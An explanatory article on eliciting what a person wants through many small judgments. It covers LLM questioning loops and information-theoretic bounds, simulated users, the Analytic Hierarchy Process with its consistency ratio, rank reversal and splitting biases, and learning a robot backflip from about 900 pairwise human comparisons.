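# Eliciting precise intent through many small human judgments instead of one specification

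## What it means to specify a task by answering small questions

A person can tell a machine what to make either by describing the finished thing or by answering a series of short questions while the machine works out the description. Decision analysts built formal versions of the second method in the 1970s, and language models that interview their users are its latest form.

Suppose the owner of a small yarn shop wants a website. She could write a paragraph asking for a friendly, simple site with the opening hours, some photographs and a way to buy. The builder, human or machine, follows the paragraph and delivers a site with a checkout that ships abroad. But she never ships orders. She wants people to reserve a skein and come in for it, and she didn't mention this because it was obvious to her. Alternatively, she could type "a website for my yarn shop" and get questions. Should customers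 pay on the site, or only reserve? Will you update the stock list yourself? Which of these two front pages is closer to what you want? Each question takes her a few seconds to answer, and the first establishes that she wants reservations, which her paragraph left out.

Her *intent* is what she wants from the site, including what she has not said and what she has not yet worked out. For example, she may have no view on front pages until she sees two. A *specification* is a description of the result complete enough for someone else to work from. She meant her paragraph as a specification, but it was not complete enough. *Elicitation* is drawing out her intent by asking questions, each called a *query*. The *answer model* is the builder's assumption about how her answers depend on what she wants, including how often she will answer wrongly, say by misreading "reserve". *Fidelity* is how closely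 the finished site matches her intent, by some stated measure.

Omissions like hers are common. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Even people who have a complete specification tend to drop parts of it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had to convey a full instruction through a chat window and conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. Liu and colleagues judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project itself, without asking, much as a builder could see from the yarn shop's sales records that it has never shipped a parcel.

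### The loop

Most elicitation methods run some version of one loop. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, lay it out for a language model in five steps. With the decision to stop made explicit, and on the yarn shop, it goes like this:

1. Hold a set of possible intents: the different sites she might mean, each with a probability.
2. Choose a query, usually by drafting several and keeping the one whose answer should narrow the set most.
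3. Take her answer.
4. Update the set, so that sites that fit the answer gain probability and the others lose it.
5. Stop, or go back to step 2.
6. Act: build the site that now looks most likely.

The answer model matters at step 4. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023), a language model had to find which of ten products a shopper wanted, and it ruled out every product that didn't fit an answer. That is quick, but one mistaken answer removes the right product for good. An answer model that allows for mistakes lowers an option's probability instead of removing it. If "reserve only" starts at 50% and she answers wrongly 15% of the time, her answer of "reserve" raises it to 85%, and a second, independent answer pointing the same way raises it to about 97%.

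Step 2 works only if she can answer the question. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants "a unique tone" for an essay but does not know which tone when the assistant asks. The user finds out only by reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. When users don't yet know what they want, showing them a pair of examples works better than asking them directly.

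### How many answers it takes

If ten yes-or-no features distinguish the sites she might want, and every combination is equally likely, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sites. The most a yes-or-no answer can be guaranteed to rule out is half of the remaining sites, which gives one bit of information. Ten such answers narrow 1,024 sites to one. Nine aren't enough to distinguish all the sites, because nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 possible combinations.

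The possibilities are rarely equally likely, which reduces the average number of questions needed. *Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a set of possibilities, in bits. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) states that any yes-or-no strategy needs, on average, at least as many questions as the entropy of the starting probabilities. If half of all yarn shops want one standard site and the other 1,023 designs share the remaining half equally, the entropy is about 6 bits. A builder who knows these probabilities then needs an average of at least six or so questions, instead of the ten needed if every design were equally likely.

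These are minimums, and real questioning takes more questions. The same paper notes that the strategy with the fewest questions may need arbitrarily complicated ones. For example, "Is your site among these 512?" splits the set in half, but no shop owner could answer it. Practical systems look for ordinary questions that come close to an even split. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a language model playing Twenty Questions about animals drafts up to 15 yes-or-no questions meant to split its current list roughly in half. The system then estimates each question's expected information gain, the number of bits of uncertainty its answer should remove, and asks the one with the highest estimate. Once two or fewer animals remain, it names one. Choosing questions by information gain can reduce the number needed even on small problems. Identifying one of ten equally likely products takes 3.3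 bits of information. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose questions by how much uncertainty they should remove, three questions found the right product more often than four questions from a model that asked the first question it generated.

All of this supposes correct answers. If she gets 15% of them wrong, the chance that ten in a row are all right is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. So the questioner has to ask more, and information theory gives the exchange rate. With an error rate e, a yes-or-no answer is worth at most 1 − H(e) bits, where H is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong:

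H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H(0.15) = 0.15 × 2.737 + 0.85 × 0.234 ≈ 0.61

1 − 0.61 = 0.39 bits per answer

10 bits ÷ 0.39 ≈ 25.6, so about 26 answers

*An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* (2020) gives this same ratio, log n / (1 − H(p)), as the approximate number of queries needed to find one target among n when each reply is wrong with probability p. For the same 1,024 sites, the ratio rises from about 14 at a 5% error rate to about 84 at 30%, and at 50% no number of answers is enough.

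Reaching the minimum number of answers requires choosing carefully which questions to repeat. Asking each of the ten questions three times and taking the majority uses 30 answers, more than the minimum, and still gets all ten right only about 53% of the time. A better method repeats only the questions whose answers are still in doubt. The minimum also depends on how much risk of a wrong result the person will accept. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed to search an ordered list, with a separate term for the allowed chance of failure. For 1,024 items, 15% errors and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 29 comparisons, though this is only a guide because the proof concerns very long lists.

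The formulas also assume that errors are independent. But someone who misunderstands "reserve" will misunderstand it all three times, and people change some of their answers from one day to the next, so 26 is probably optimistic.

### Effort against mismatch

More answers should bring the site closer to what she wants, and they cost her time. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, put the two into one quantity, which a good method makes as small as possible on average over users:

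α × effort + β × mismatch

Effort might be minutes spent or words typed. Mismatch is the distance between the judgments the person would make and the ones the machine predicts. The weights α and β express how much effort and mismatch matter, respectively. They differ by task, since a birthday card doesn't warrant 26 questions. The machine should ask another question only if the answer is expected to reduce β × mismatch by more than it adds to α × effort.

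Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, chose actual numbers. Their assistant talks with a user and then commits to one of 15 candidate tasks, and its score is

1.5 × r − 0.02 × T

where T is the number of turns taken and r runs from 0, when the assistant ranks the true task last, to 1, when it ranks it first. One place in the ranking is therefore worth about 0.107, the price of a little over five turns. At those weights asking is cheap, and an assistant should keep going for even a modest chance of improvement.

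The models that Dai and colleagues tested mostly did badly at this. Starting from vague requests such as "I need something to keep him busy", 14 models picked the right task on average 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. GPT-5.4 typically committed after one or two turns. In an easier version of the shopping task, with a more concrete opening request, people who took the assistant's place reached 48%, against 37% for the best model. When the experimenters gave the models transcripts of the people's conversations, the median model's accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%, so the models could draw the right conclusion from good questions but were poor at asking them. Newer models have since replaced these, and the percentages are probably more out of date than the finding about where the models fail.

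### Three ways to measure fidelity

Everything above leans on the word "mismatch", and researchers measure it in three different ways.

One measure is agreement on held-out choices. Li and colleagues had participants spend five minutes with a questioning model, then had the person and the model separately judge new cases. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. For the yarn shop, this would mean showing the owner twenty unseen pages and checking whether the machine can predict which she accepts. The test is clean, but a machine that predicts all twenty verdicts may still not build a site she likes, because separate answers may not add up to a coherent whole. The test also treats the later judgment as the truth. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted "user@domain.edu".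 The test counts the written rule as the mistake, which is probably right, but the score would be the same if the later answer were the mistake.

A second measure is the share of hidden requirements met. The experimenter fixes a list of requirements, withholds some or all of it from the machine, and checks the finished work against the list. Liu and colleagues built 64 such tasks with five requirements each. Working from a partial instruction, GPT-5.6-Sol met 48.8% of the requirements at its first delivery, but it met all five in only 10.9% of the tasks. Either figure alone would mislead a reader. The score also depends on which requirements are counted. Kim and colleagues leave out any requirement that none of the tested models satisfied, so a full score in their study would not mean that the work was complete.

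A system can also learn more about what a user wants without producing better work. In all fifteen combinations of user type and benchmark in *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), one method recovered more of the user's hidden intent than a simpler method that just asked, but its finished work wasn't always better.

The third measure is the person's own verdict. Kim and colleagues had 75 people complete writing tasks and rate the experience. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of an automated service agent, then graded its success on a five-option scale and rated such things as its efficiency and whether they would use it again. The benchmark's automatic check, which tests only whether the final database is correct, was largely unrelated to people's ratings of service quality. Of the three measures,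 the person's verdict is the closest to the ordinary meaning of "what she wanted". It is also the most expensive, and a pleasant conversation can raise it without improving the site.

### Simulated users

Recruiting people is expensive, so many experiments replace them with a *simulated user*, a language model that is told what a person wants and plays that person. In the ten-product test, GPT-4 was given the target product and answered the questions. A simulated user also makes comparisons repeatable, because two methods can face the same "person" with the same intent. The experimenter knows that intent exactly, which is never true with a real shop owner.

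Simulated users may not behave like the people they replace. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated users with their human participants on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and rarely pushed back when the agent made mistakes. The best of them scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, compared with 92.7 when people were compared with one another. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate could shift by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

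Dai and colleagues got a more encouraging result. When they replaced their simulated user with real people, assistants found the right product 40.9% of the time, compared with 42.0% with the simulation. But those people were describing purchases they had already made. Nobody can run the same check on someone who does not yet know what they want, because there is no true answer to compare with.

Simulated users are difficult to test. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) sabotaged simulated users in ten ways, such as changing their goal or telling them to approve broken work, and then applied three existing evaluation methods. Each method detected only five or six of the ten changes, and their combined scores were higher for users who approved broken work than for normal users. A simulated user who approves broken work would make almost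 any questioning method look faithful. Comparing two methods on the same simulated user is probably safer than relying on the absolute percentages, but a user who never tires will favour the method that asks more questions.

### The case for one written specification

The yarn shop owner's paragraph failed because it was incomplete, and a better one would have worked. A complete specification is very effective once somebody has it. When Liu and colleagues gave models the full specification, eight of the twelve met every requirement in 61% to 83% of tasks, 53 to 67 percentage points more than they did at first delivery from the partial instruction.

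A reader can also check a written specification from end to end for gaps and contradictions, which a pile of answers doesn't allow. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes this problem in programming by conversation. As the exchange grows, requirements are left implicit or scattered across prompts, so it is hard to tell whether they are complete or consistent. The problem gets worse with more answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) observed that training assistants on human preferences usually took tens of thousands of labels, and that nobody could feasibly understand or summarise their combined effect. They replaced the labels about harmful behaviour with around ten written principles.

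A text also gives people something to argue over. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that outsiders can "read, inspect, and debate" the company's public document on how its models should behave. It also reports that writing trade-offs down precisely made disagreements concrete enough that consensus was often possible. OpenAI also publishes tests that compare its models' behaviour with the text. If the yarn shop has two owners, this matters more than the number of bits, because they can discuss a sentence about shipping much more easily than forty taps on a screen.

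Written specifications also have problems. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that putting every requirement into a single prompt lowered performance, because the models of the time followed long instructions poorly. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 software repositories. They found that implementation detail may help coding agents but make specifications more likely to become outdated. They also suggest that some of the benefit to individuals comes from having to clarify what they want before handing the work over. Questions can prompt this clarification too, and a questioner can write up the answers as a page for the owner to read and correct before anyone builds the site.

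## The Analytic Hierarchy Process: a goal split into pairwise comparisons

The yarn shop owner could have worked through a fixed scheme of small judgments decades before a language model could interview her. Thomas Saaty, a mathematician at the Wharton School, described the scheme in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (1977). It became known as the Analytic Hierarchy Process, or AHP, and was the first widely used way to split a goal into a tree and judge it piece by piece. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) covers 61 environmental and energy decisions, 20 of which used AHP.

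Every question in the method is a *pairwise comparison*, in which a person judges which of two things matters more and how strongly. She never has to write down a weight, because the method calculates the weights from her comparisons.

### From comparisons to weights

The owner starts by building a *goal tree*, with the goal at the top, the criteria underneath, finer criteria under those, and the options at the bottom. Suppose her goal is a site that suits the shop, and her three criteria are that reserving a skein is easy (A), the stock list is up to date (B), and the site looks like the shop (C).

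She then compares the criteria that share a parent, two at a time. Saaty's scale runs from 1 to 9, where 1 means equal importance, 3 a slight preference, 5 a strong one, 7 a dominance demonstrated in practice, and 9 the strongest preference possible. The even numbers are for compromises between neighboring values. If she rates A over B at 3, the method enters 1/3 for B over A, so she doesn't have to make the reverse comparison. Saaty stopped at 9 because psychological experiments suggested that people get confused when they compare more than seven things at once, give or take two.

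Say she rates A over B at 3, B over C at 2 and A over C at 6. Her answers fill a table:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| **C** | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

These answers are consistent, since 3 × 2 = 6, and the weights that fit them are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Each row of the table gives three estimates of one criterion's weight. A's weight should equal 1 times itself, 3 times B's weight and 6 times C's weight, and all three come to 6/9. These estimates therefore add up to three times A's weight, and the same holds for B and C. In linear algebra, a list of numbers that a table multiplies by one common factor is an *eigenvector* of the table, and the factor, here 3, is its *eigenvalue*.

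Now suppose she rates A over C at only 2. No set of weights fits all three answers any more. As a compromise, the method uses the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the *principal eigenvector*, which gives weights of about 0.55, 0.26 and 0.19. The three estimates of A's weight are now 0.55, 0.79 and 0.38, which add up to about 3.136 times A's weight instead of 3 times.

The last step is to multiply the weights down the tree. In her tree, easy reserving (weight 6/9) might have two parts, few steps and a layout that works on a phone. If she rates the first over the second at 3, their weights within the branch are 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying each by 6/9 gives overall weights of 0.50 and 0.17. At the bottom of the tree, she compares the candidate sites on each criterion in the same way. A site's score is the sum of its weights on the criteria, each multiplied by that criterion's overall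 weight.

Saaty tested the arithmetic on questions with known answers. One test used judgments of how much farther one city was from Philadelphia than another, covering all 15 pairs of six cities. The resulting weights put the cities in the right order. Tokyo's share of the total distance came out as 0.397, against a true 0.361, and Chicago's as 0.033, against 0.032. Montreal, the nearest, came out about 40% too far away. This is good evidence that rough comparisons can recover a quantity the judge knows something about. It is weaker evidence that they can measure importance, which can't be checked against a known answer. Saaty also noticed that a good judge did well on any scale, even when estimating directly without comparisons.

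### The consistency ratio

The amount by which the eigenvalue exceeds the number of items measures how far the answers conflict. Saaty divides it by the number of items minus one, and then by the average value for tables filled in at random:

(3.136 − 3) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.068

0.068 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.12

The result is the *consistency ratio*. Analysts usually want it below 0.1, so the owner's second set of answers fails. The 0.58 is the commonly used random average for three items. Saaty's first sample of 50 random tables gave 0.416, which would make the ratio 0.16.

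A high ratio shows that the answers conflict, but not which one caused the conflict. Three corrections would each bring the owner's ratio to zero. Raising A over C back to 6 gives weights of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. Lowering A over B to 1 gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Making C one and a half times as important as B gives 0.55, 0.18 and 0.27, which moves the look of the site above the stock list. Only she knows which she meant, so the best response to a high ratio is to ask her again.

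A low consistency ratio doesn't mean that the answers are right. Saaty wrote that improving consistency does not bring the result closer to the "real" answer. If the owner repeats the same misunderstanding in every comparison, her answers still agree perfectly. A low ratio is also no evidence of careful judgment when the procedure guarantees it. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) describes a system that calculates the comparisons from distances in data, which makes them consistent by design. Bana e Costa and Vansnick also objected that the weights, which come from the principal eigenvector, can contradict how strongly a person said she prefers one thing to another. She may prefer A to B more strongly than C to D, while the weights imply the reverse.

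### What the tree saves

Comparing every pair of n items takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so a flat list of 27 criteria takes 351. A tree with three branches at each of three levels has the same 27 criteria at the bottom. It has 13 groups of three, with one at the top, three below that and nine at the lowest level. Each group takes three comparisons, so the whole tree takes 39. At ten seconds a comparison, the owner finishes in six and a half minutes instead of nearly an hour.

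Most of the comparisons she skips would have served as cross-checks. Twenty-six well-chosen comparisons are enough to determine 27 weights, with or without a tree. The flat list therefore has 325 spare comparisons, which can expose and average out mistakes, while the tree has only 13, one in each group. A careless answer in the top group shifts the weights of all 27 criteria, and only one spare comparison can reveal it. No question directly compares criteria from different branches.

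The shorter questionnaire depends on the assumption that she can judge each level without looking at the levels below. Saaty (1991), in *Some Mathematical Concepts of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, makes this strong assumption part of how to build the tree. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, describes a job seeker who calls salary her most important goal but would not take a worse job for 10 Finnish marks more. How much salary matters depends on how far the salaries on offer differ, and Marttunen and colleagues note that AHP comparisons typically leave these ranges out.

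Adding up scores also requires that what she wants on one criterion doesn't depend on how the site does on another. Pöyhönen writes that this condition often fails and that analysts mostly don't check it. Such dependence is one reason sensible separate answers can produce an overall result that nobody would choose.

Someone also has to build the tree before the questions start. In a yarn shop, the groups are fairly obvious. *Consistent clustering of entries in large pairwise comparison matrices* describes experts who had to compare 15 districts of a water network that had no clear grouping. Without a tree, they would need 105 comparisons.

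### A new option can reverse the old order

Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, found a fault that appears even when every answer is perfectly consistent. Their example works for three candidate sites, P, Q and R, and three equally important criteria. The middle columns show how the sites compare on each criterion:

| Site | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score | Score after adding a copy of Q |
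|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Q | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of Q | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

Q wins at first, but P wins after the builder adds an exact copy of Q, even though the owner's judgments about P, Q and R haven't changed. This *rank reversal* happens because the options' weights on each criterion must add up to 1. On criterion 1, where Q is strong, Q's weight drops from 0.82 to 0.45 because its copy gets an equal weight. On criterion 2, where P is strong, P's weight only drops from 0.82 to 0.75 because the copy scores poorly.

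Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas defended the result. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) summarises their argument that adding an option can legitimately change the decision. This is reasonable where scarcity matters. For example, a customer may lose interest in a hand-dyed skein after finding a whole shelf of identical ones. But a duplicate draft of a website gives the owner no reason to change her mind about the other drafts, so Belton and Gear's objection seems right for cases like hers. According to *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004), even removing a criterion on which all the options are equal can reverse the order.

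The fault is in the arithmetic, so an analyst can fix it without asking the person more questions. *AHP rank reversal, normalization and aggregation rules* (1994) recommends multiplying the ratios across criteria instead of adding the shares. In the example, P then scores 1 × 9 × 8 = 72 and Q scores 9 × 1 × 9 = 81, and Q stays ahead no matter how many copies the builder adds.

### A finer branch can get more weight

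Other errors come from the person answering. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight trees that always had three objectives but spelled them out in three, four, five or six attributes. The more finely divided parts of the tree got significantly more weight, an effect called the *splitting bias*. It appeared with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that derived the weights from overall judgments. Weber and colleagues attributed it to salience, meaning that people think more readily of things they see spelled out.

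Pöyhönen reports a later experiment in which people gave the second of two branches an average weight of 0.47 when they weighted the branches as wholes. When they weighted the parts instead, two in the first branch and four in the second, the second branch's parts totaled 0.64 on average. Equal weights for all six parts would have given the second branch 0.67, so the average was close to what people would produce by ignoring the content.

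One person in the same experiment hardly moved, from 0.77 to 0.79. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warned in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that group averages drift towards equal weights anyway and can't show that any one individual has the bias. In the later experiment, splitting a criterion did change individuals' weights, but it lowered the criterion's weight for some people and raised it for others.

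Researchers have two main explanations. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that people start from equal weights and then adjust too little. Pöyhönen argues that people choose numbers that express little more than a rank order. Her evidence includes a test in which "strongly more important" counted as 5 on Saaty's scale and as 2.33 on an alternative one. People chose the phrase about equally often on both scales (22% and 18% of their answers). With only two criteria, the same phrase therefore gives the favoured one a weight of 0.83 or 0.70, depending on which scale the analyst picked. Saaty's scale also prevents someone who cares about only one of ten criteria from giving it a weight above 0.50, even if they answer 9 every time.

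Most of the evidence for the splitting bias comes from people who weighted all the lowest-level criteria in one list. AHP weights each branch separately, where the opposite error seems common. Suppose one branch has two criteria, another has five, and all seven matter equally. The second branch should get two and a half times the weight of the first. A person who sees two headings and rates them equal gives each criterion in the first branch a weight of 0.25 and each one in the second 0.10.

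Marttunen and colleagues found this pattern in real decisions and called it the asymmetry bias. They compared the smallest and largest branches in 103 sets of weights, and the criteria in the smallest branch had the higher average weight in 71% of them. Some of those criteria may have deserved the higher weight, since nobody knows the participants' true weights. But only five of the 61 trees had branches of equal size, so the bias could have affected most of them.

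Telling people about the splitting bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Some analysts hide the lower levels until the person has weighted the upper ones. This stops a heading from gaining weight because it is split into more parts, but makes it harder to know what the heading covers. For the yarn shop, it would be simpler to add up the weights of the three criteria about photographs and, if they outweigh reservations, ask the owner whether she meant that.

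### Whether the parts beat an overall judgment

Splitting up a decision is worthwhile only if combining the parts gives a better judgment than the person would have made about the whole. One statistical argument for splitting is that random errors in many small judgments partly cancel when the method combines them. Morera and Budescu (2001), in *Random error reduction in analytic hierarchies*, found support for this in AHP, where judgments built up from parts were more consistent than judgments of the whole.

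An earlier experiment, *A Psychometric Analysis of the Divide-and-Conquer Principle in Multicriteria Decision-Making* (Morera and Budescu, 1998), gave a less favourable result. It compared judgments built from parts with judgments of the whole, using AHP and SMARTS, a method in which people weight criteria by how much an improvement on each is worth. If splitting helps, the judgments built from parts should be more stable over time, but AHP's were not when measured by rank order. Making the decision more complex had no significant effect on how well the two kinds of judgment agreed. *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997) added a comparison with an objective criterion and concluded that the benefit of splitting depends on the outcome measured.

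The weights people give also depend on how the questionnaire groups the criteria. In *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models*, Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and John (1987) had 37 non-experts weight the same criteria for energy options both branch by branch and in a single list. Marttunen and colleagues report that in every such comparison the branch-by-branch weights varied more. This is at least partly because the weights at each level are multiplied together. Someone who splits the weight 70 to 30 at each of two levels gets final weights ranging from 0.09 to 0.49, a ratio of more than five to one.

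Newer methods have the same kind of problem. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) used a trade-off method to ask 336 people about choosing an apartment. The weights shifted depending on whether the questions used the most or the least important attribute as the reference point. Using both reference points reduced the bias.

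### Language models that make the comparisons

Recent systems that use AHP mostly replace the person with a language model. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had four small models choose criteria, compare them and answer legal questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.3% with ordinary prompting, 78.3% with instructions to follow AHP, and 81.7% when several copies split the steps. Mistral and Llama 3 scored lower with the AHP instructions than without them. The final benchmark has only 60 questions, so GPT-4o-mini's gain from the instructions is about three answers, and stronger models have since replaced all four.

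Models also contradict themselves. *CritLens* (2026) reports an experiment in which only 57.3% of a language model's comparison tables met the consistency requirement, so its system has people revise the model's criteria. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites evidence that models' preferences are often circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. One response is to allow for uncertainty in each comparison instead of requiring exact numbers, as the version of the method in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) does.

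The weights in these systems express the model's judgment of what matters, and the owner of the yarn shop has answered no questions, so better consistency would not make this elicitation. In *Boosting the Learning for Ranking Patterns* (2026), the user still makes the comparisons, and a hierarchy reduces how many are needed. A language model can also write the tree of questions for the person to answer.

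People do not find the comparisons easy either. To build their benchmark, Han and colleagues recruited pairs of law students and trained them at length with an expert in the method, but discarded 12 of the 20 sets of answers because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent.

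## A simulated robot taught a backflip with about 900 comparisons

The Analytic Hierarchy Process requires someone to name the criteria first. This is hard for a backflip, because most people can recognise a good one but few could list what makes it good. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also used pairwise comparisons, but without a list of criteria. They showed a person two 1.5-second clips of a simulated one-legged robot, asked which was closer to a backflip, and repeated this about 900 times.

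The answers took less than an hour, and by the end the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. Meanwhile, the robot practiced for about 70 hours in simulation, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, also spent two hours writing a formula to specify the backflip directly, scoring such things as the robot's backward roll and height. The robot that learned from the formula did flip, but less elegantly. This is a single example, and the researchers answered the 900 questions themselves, knowing how the method would use their answers.

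Other new behaviours took similar effort. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. A car in the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300, though it had trouble when the background changed.

Tasks with a known score allowed a stricter test, because the researchers could hide the score during training and then use it to grade the result. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as ordinary training with the score. With 5,500 comparisons, the system clearly improved at most of the seven Atari games tested, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In ordinary Enduro, training on people's answers worked better than training on the score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car.

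Hired contractors made most of the comparisons for these tasks. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task took between half an hour and five hours. The contractors followed short written instructions, such as to favor a robot that moves to the right as fast as possible, so their comparisons conveyed a goal that somebody had already put into words. The backflip is closer to real elicitation, because the researchers' own attempt to write down the goal had produced a worse result than the comparisons did.

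### From choices to a reward function

A *reward function* gives a score to each moment of behaviour, and *reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error to get a higher total. The 2017 method learned the score and the behaviour side by side:

1. The robot acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its behaviour to earn more of the reward that the current reward function predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from this behaviour. The person chooses one, calls a tie, or skips the pair.
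3. The system adjusts the reward function, which is a neural network, to fit the answers so far. All three steps keep running until training ends.

The person saw at most 45 minutes of the robot's 70 hours of practice, and the reward function scored the rest.

Step 3 needs an answer model. Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the rewards in clip A add up to R(A) and those in clip B to R(B), the probability that the person chooses A is

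P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Suppose the network gives a plain hop a total of 2 and a half-finished flip a total of 1, and the person chooses the flip. The formula gave that choice a probability of only 27%. Fitting changes the network to make the person's answers more probable, in this case by raising the flip's reward relative to the hop's. The change also raises the reward for similar movements in clips that nobody has compared, which is how 900 answers can cover 70 hours.

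With a difference of 10, the formula gives a wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, but people press the wrong key more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, though real answers can be noisier. This assumption caps the probability of any choice at 95%.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. They showed clips because single frames would have taken many more comparisons to reach the same result.

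### Choosing the next pair

To choose pairs, the system trained three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the answers. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, used all three networks to predict the person's answer to each, and showed the person the pairs where the predictions differed most. When the predictions match, the person's answer probably won't add much information.

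The evidence for this sensible-sounding rule was weak. When Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random choice, they found that the rule had been making performance worse in some tasks. They called it a crude approximation, and would have preferred to choose pairs by the expected value of the answer. These tests used simulated answers that were always correct, so the rule can't have hurt performance by choosing pairs that people found too hard. Perhaps the networks disagreed most about odd clips that had little to do with the task.

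Some comparisons are too close for a person to judge. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, at anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would split the range in half, but nobody can see the difference. A popular rule at the time, *volume removal*, chose the question expected to rule out the most candidate intents. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a comparison of two identical clips gets the highest score this rule can give. The rule favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, even when that is only because the person is guessing.

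Information gain doesn't have this fault, because it subtracts the guessing:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the person's intent were known

Suppose two questions each split the possible intents evenly between their two options, so that the first term is one bit for both. In the harder question, the options differ by 0.2 in reward. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the person picks their favourite only 55% of the time, and the answer gives about 0.007 bits of information. In the easier question, the options differ by 3, the person picks their favourite 95% of the time, and the answer gives about 0.72 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

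Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule without knowing which was which. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The researchers had first asked everyone to rank the relevant features to make their answers more consistent, so people who haven't done this would probably find the questions harder.

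Subtracting a cost for each question, such as the time it takes, also tells the robot when to stop.

Information gain is only as reliable as the model of how people answer. With a fixed level of noise, the Bradley–Terry formula favours options that are far apart. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) argues that people are instead most confident when the options are some ideal distance apart. People may also overlook some differences between two options. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives every feature a separate attention weight for each query, and a weight of zero means the feature played no part in the answer. Without something like this, a system could conclude that the yarn shop owner doesn't care about opening hours when she just didn't notice that one page left them out.

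### The minimum number of comparisons

About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the backflip, but the experiment doesn't show the minimum needed. A lower bound can be calculated for the simpler problem of ranking n items by one person's preferences. For example, 100 draft front pages can be ordered in 100! ways, a number with 158 digits. If each comparison gives one bit of information, finding the right order takes at least 525 comparisons. This lower bound grows on the order of n log n, and ordinary sorting methods come close to it.

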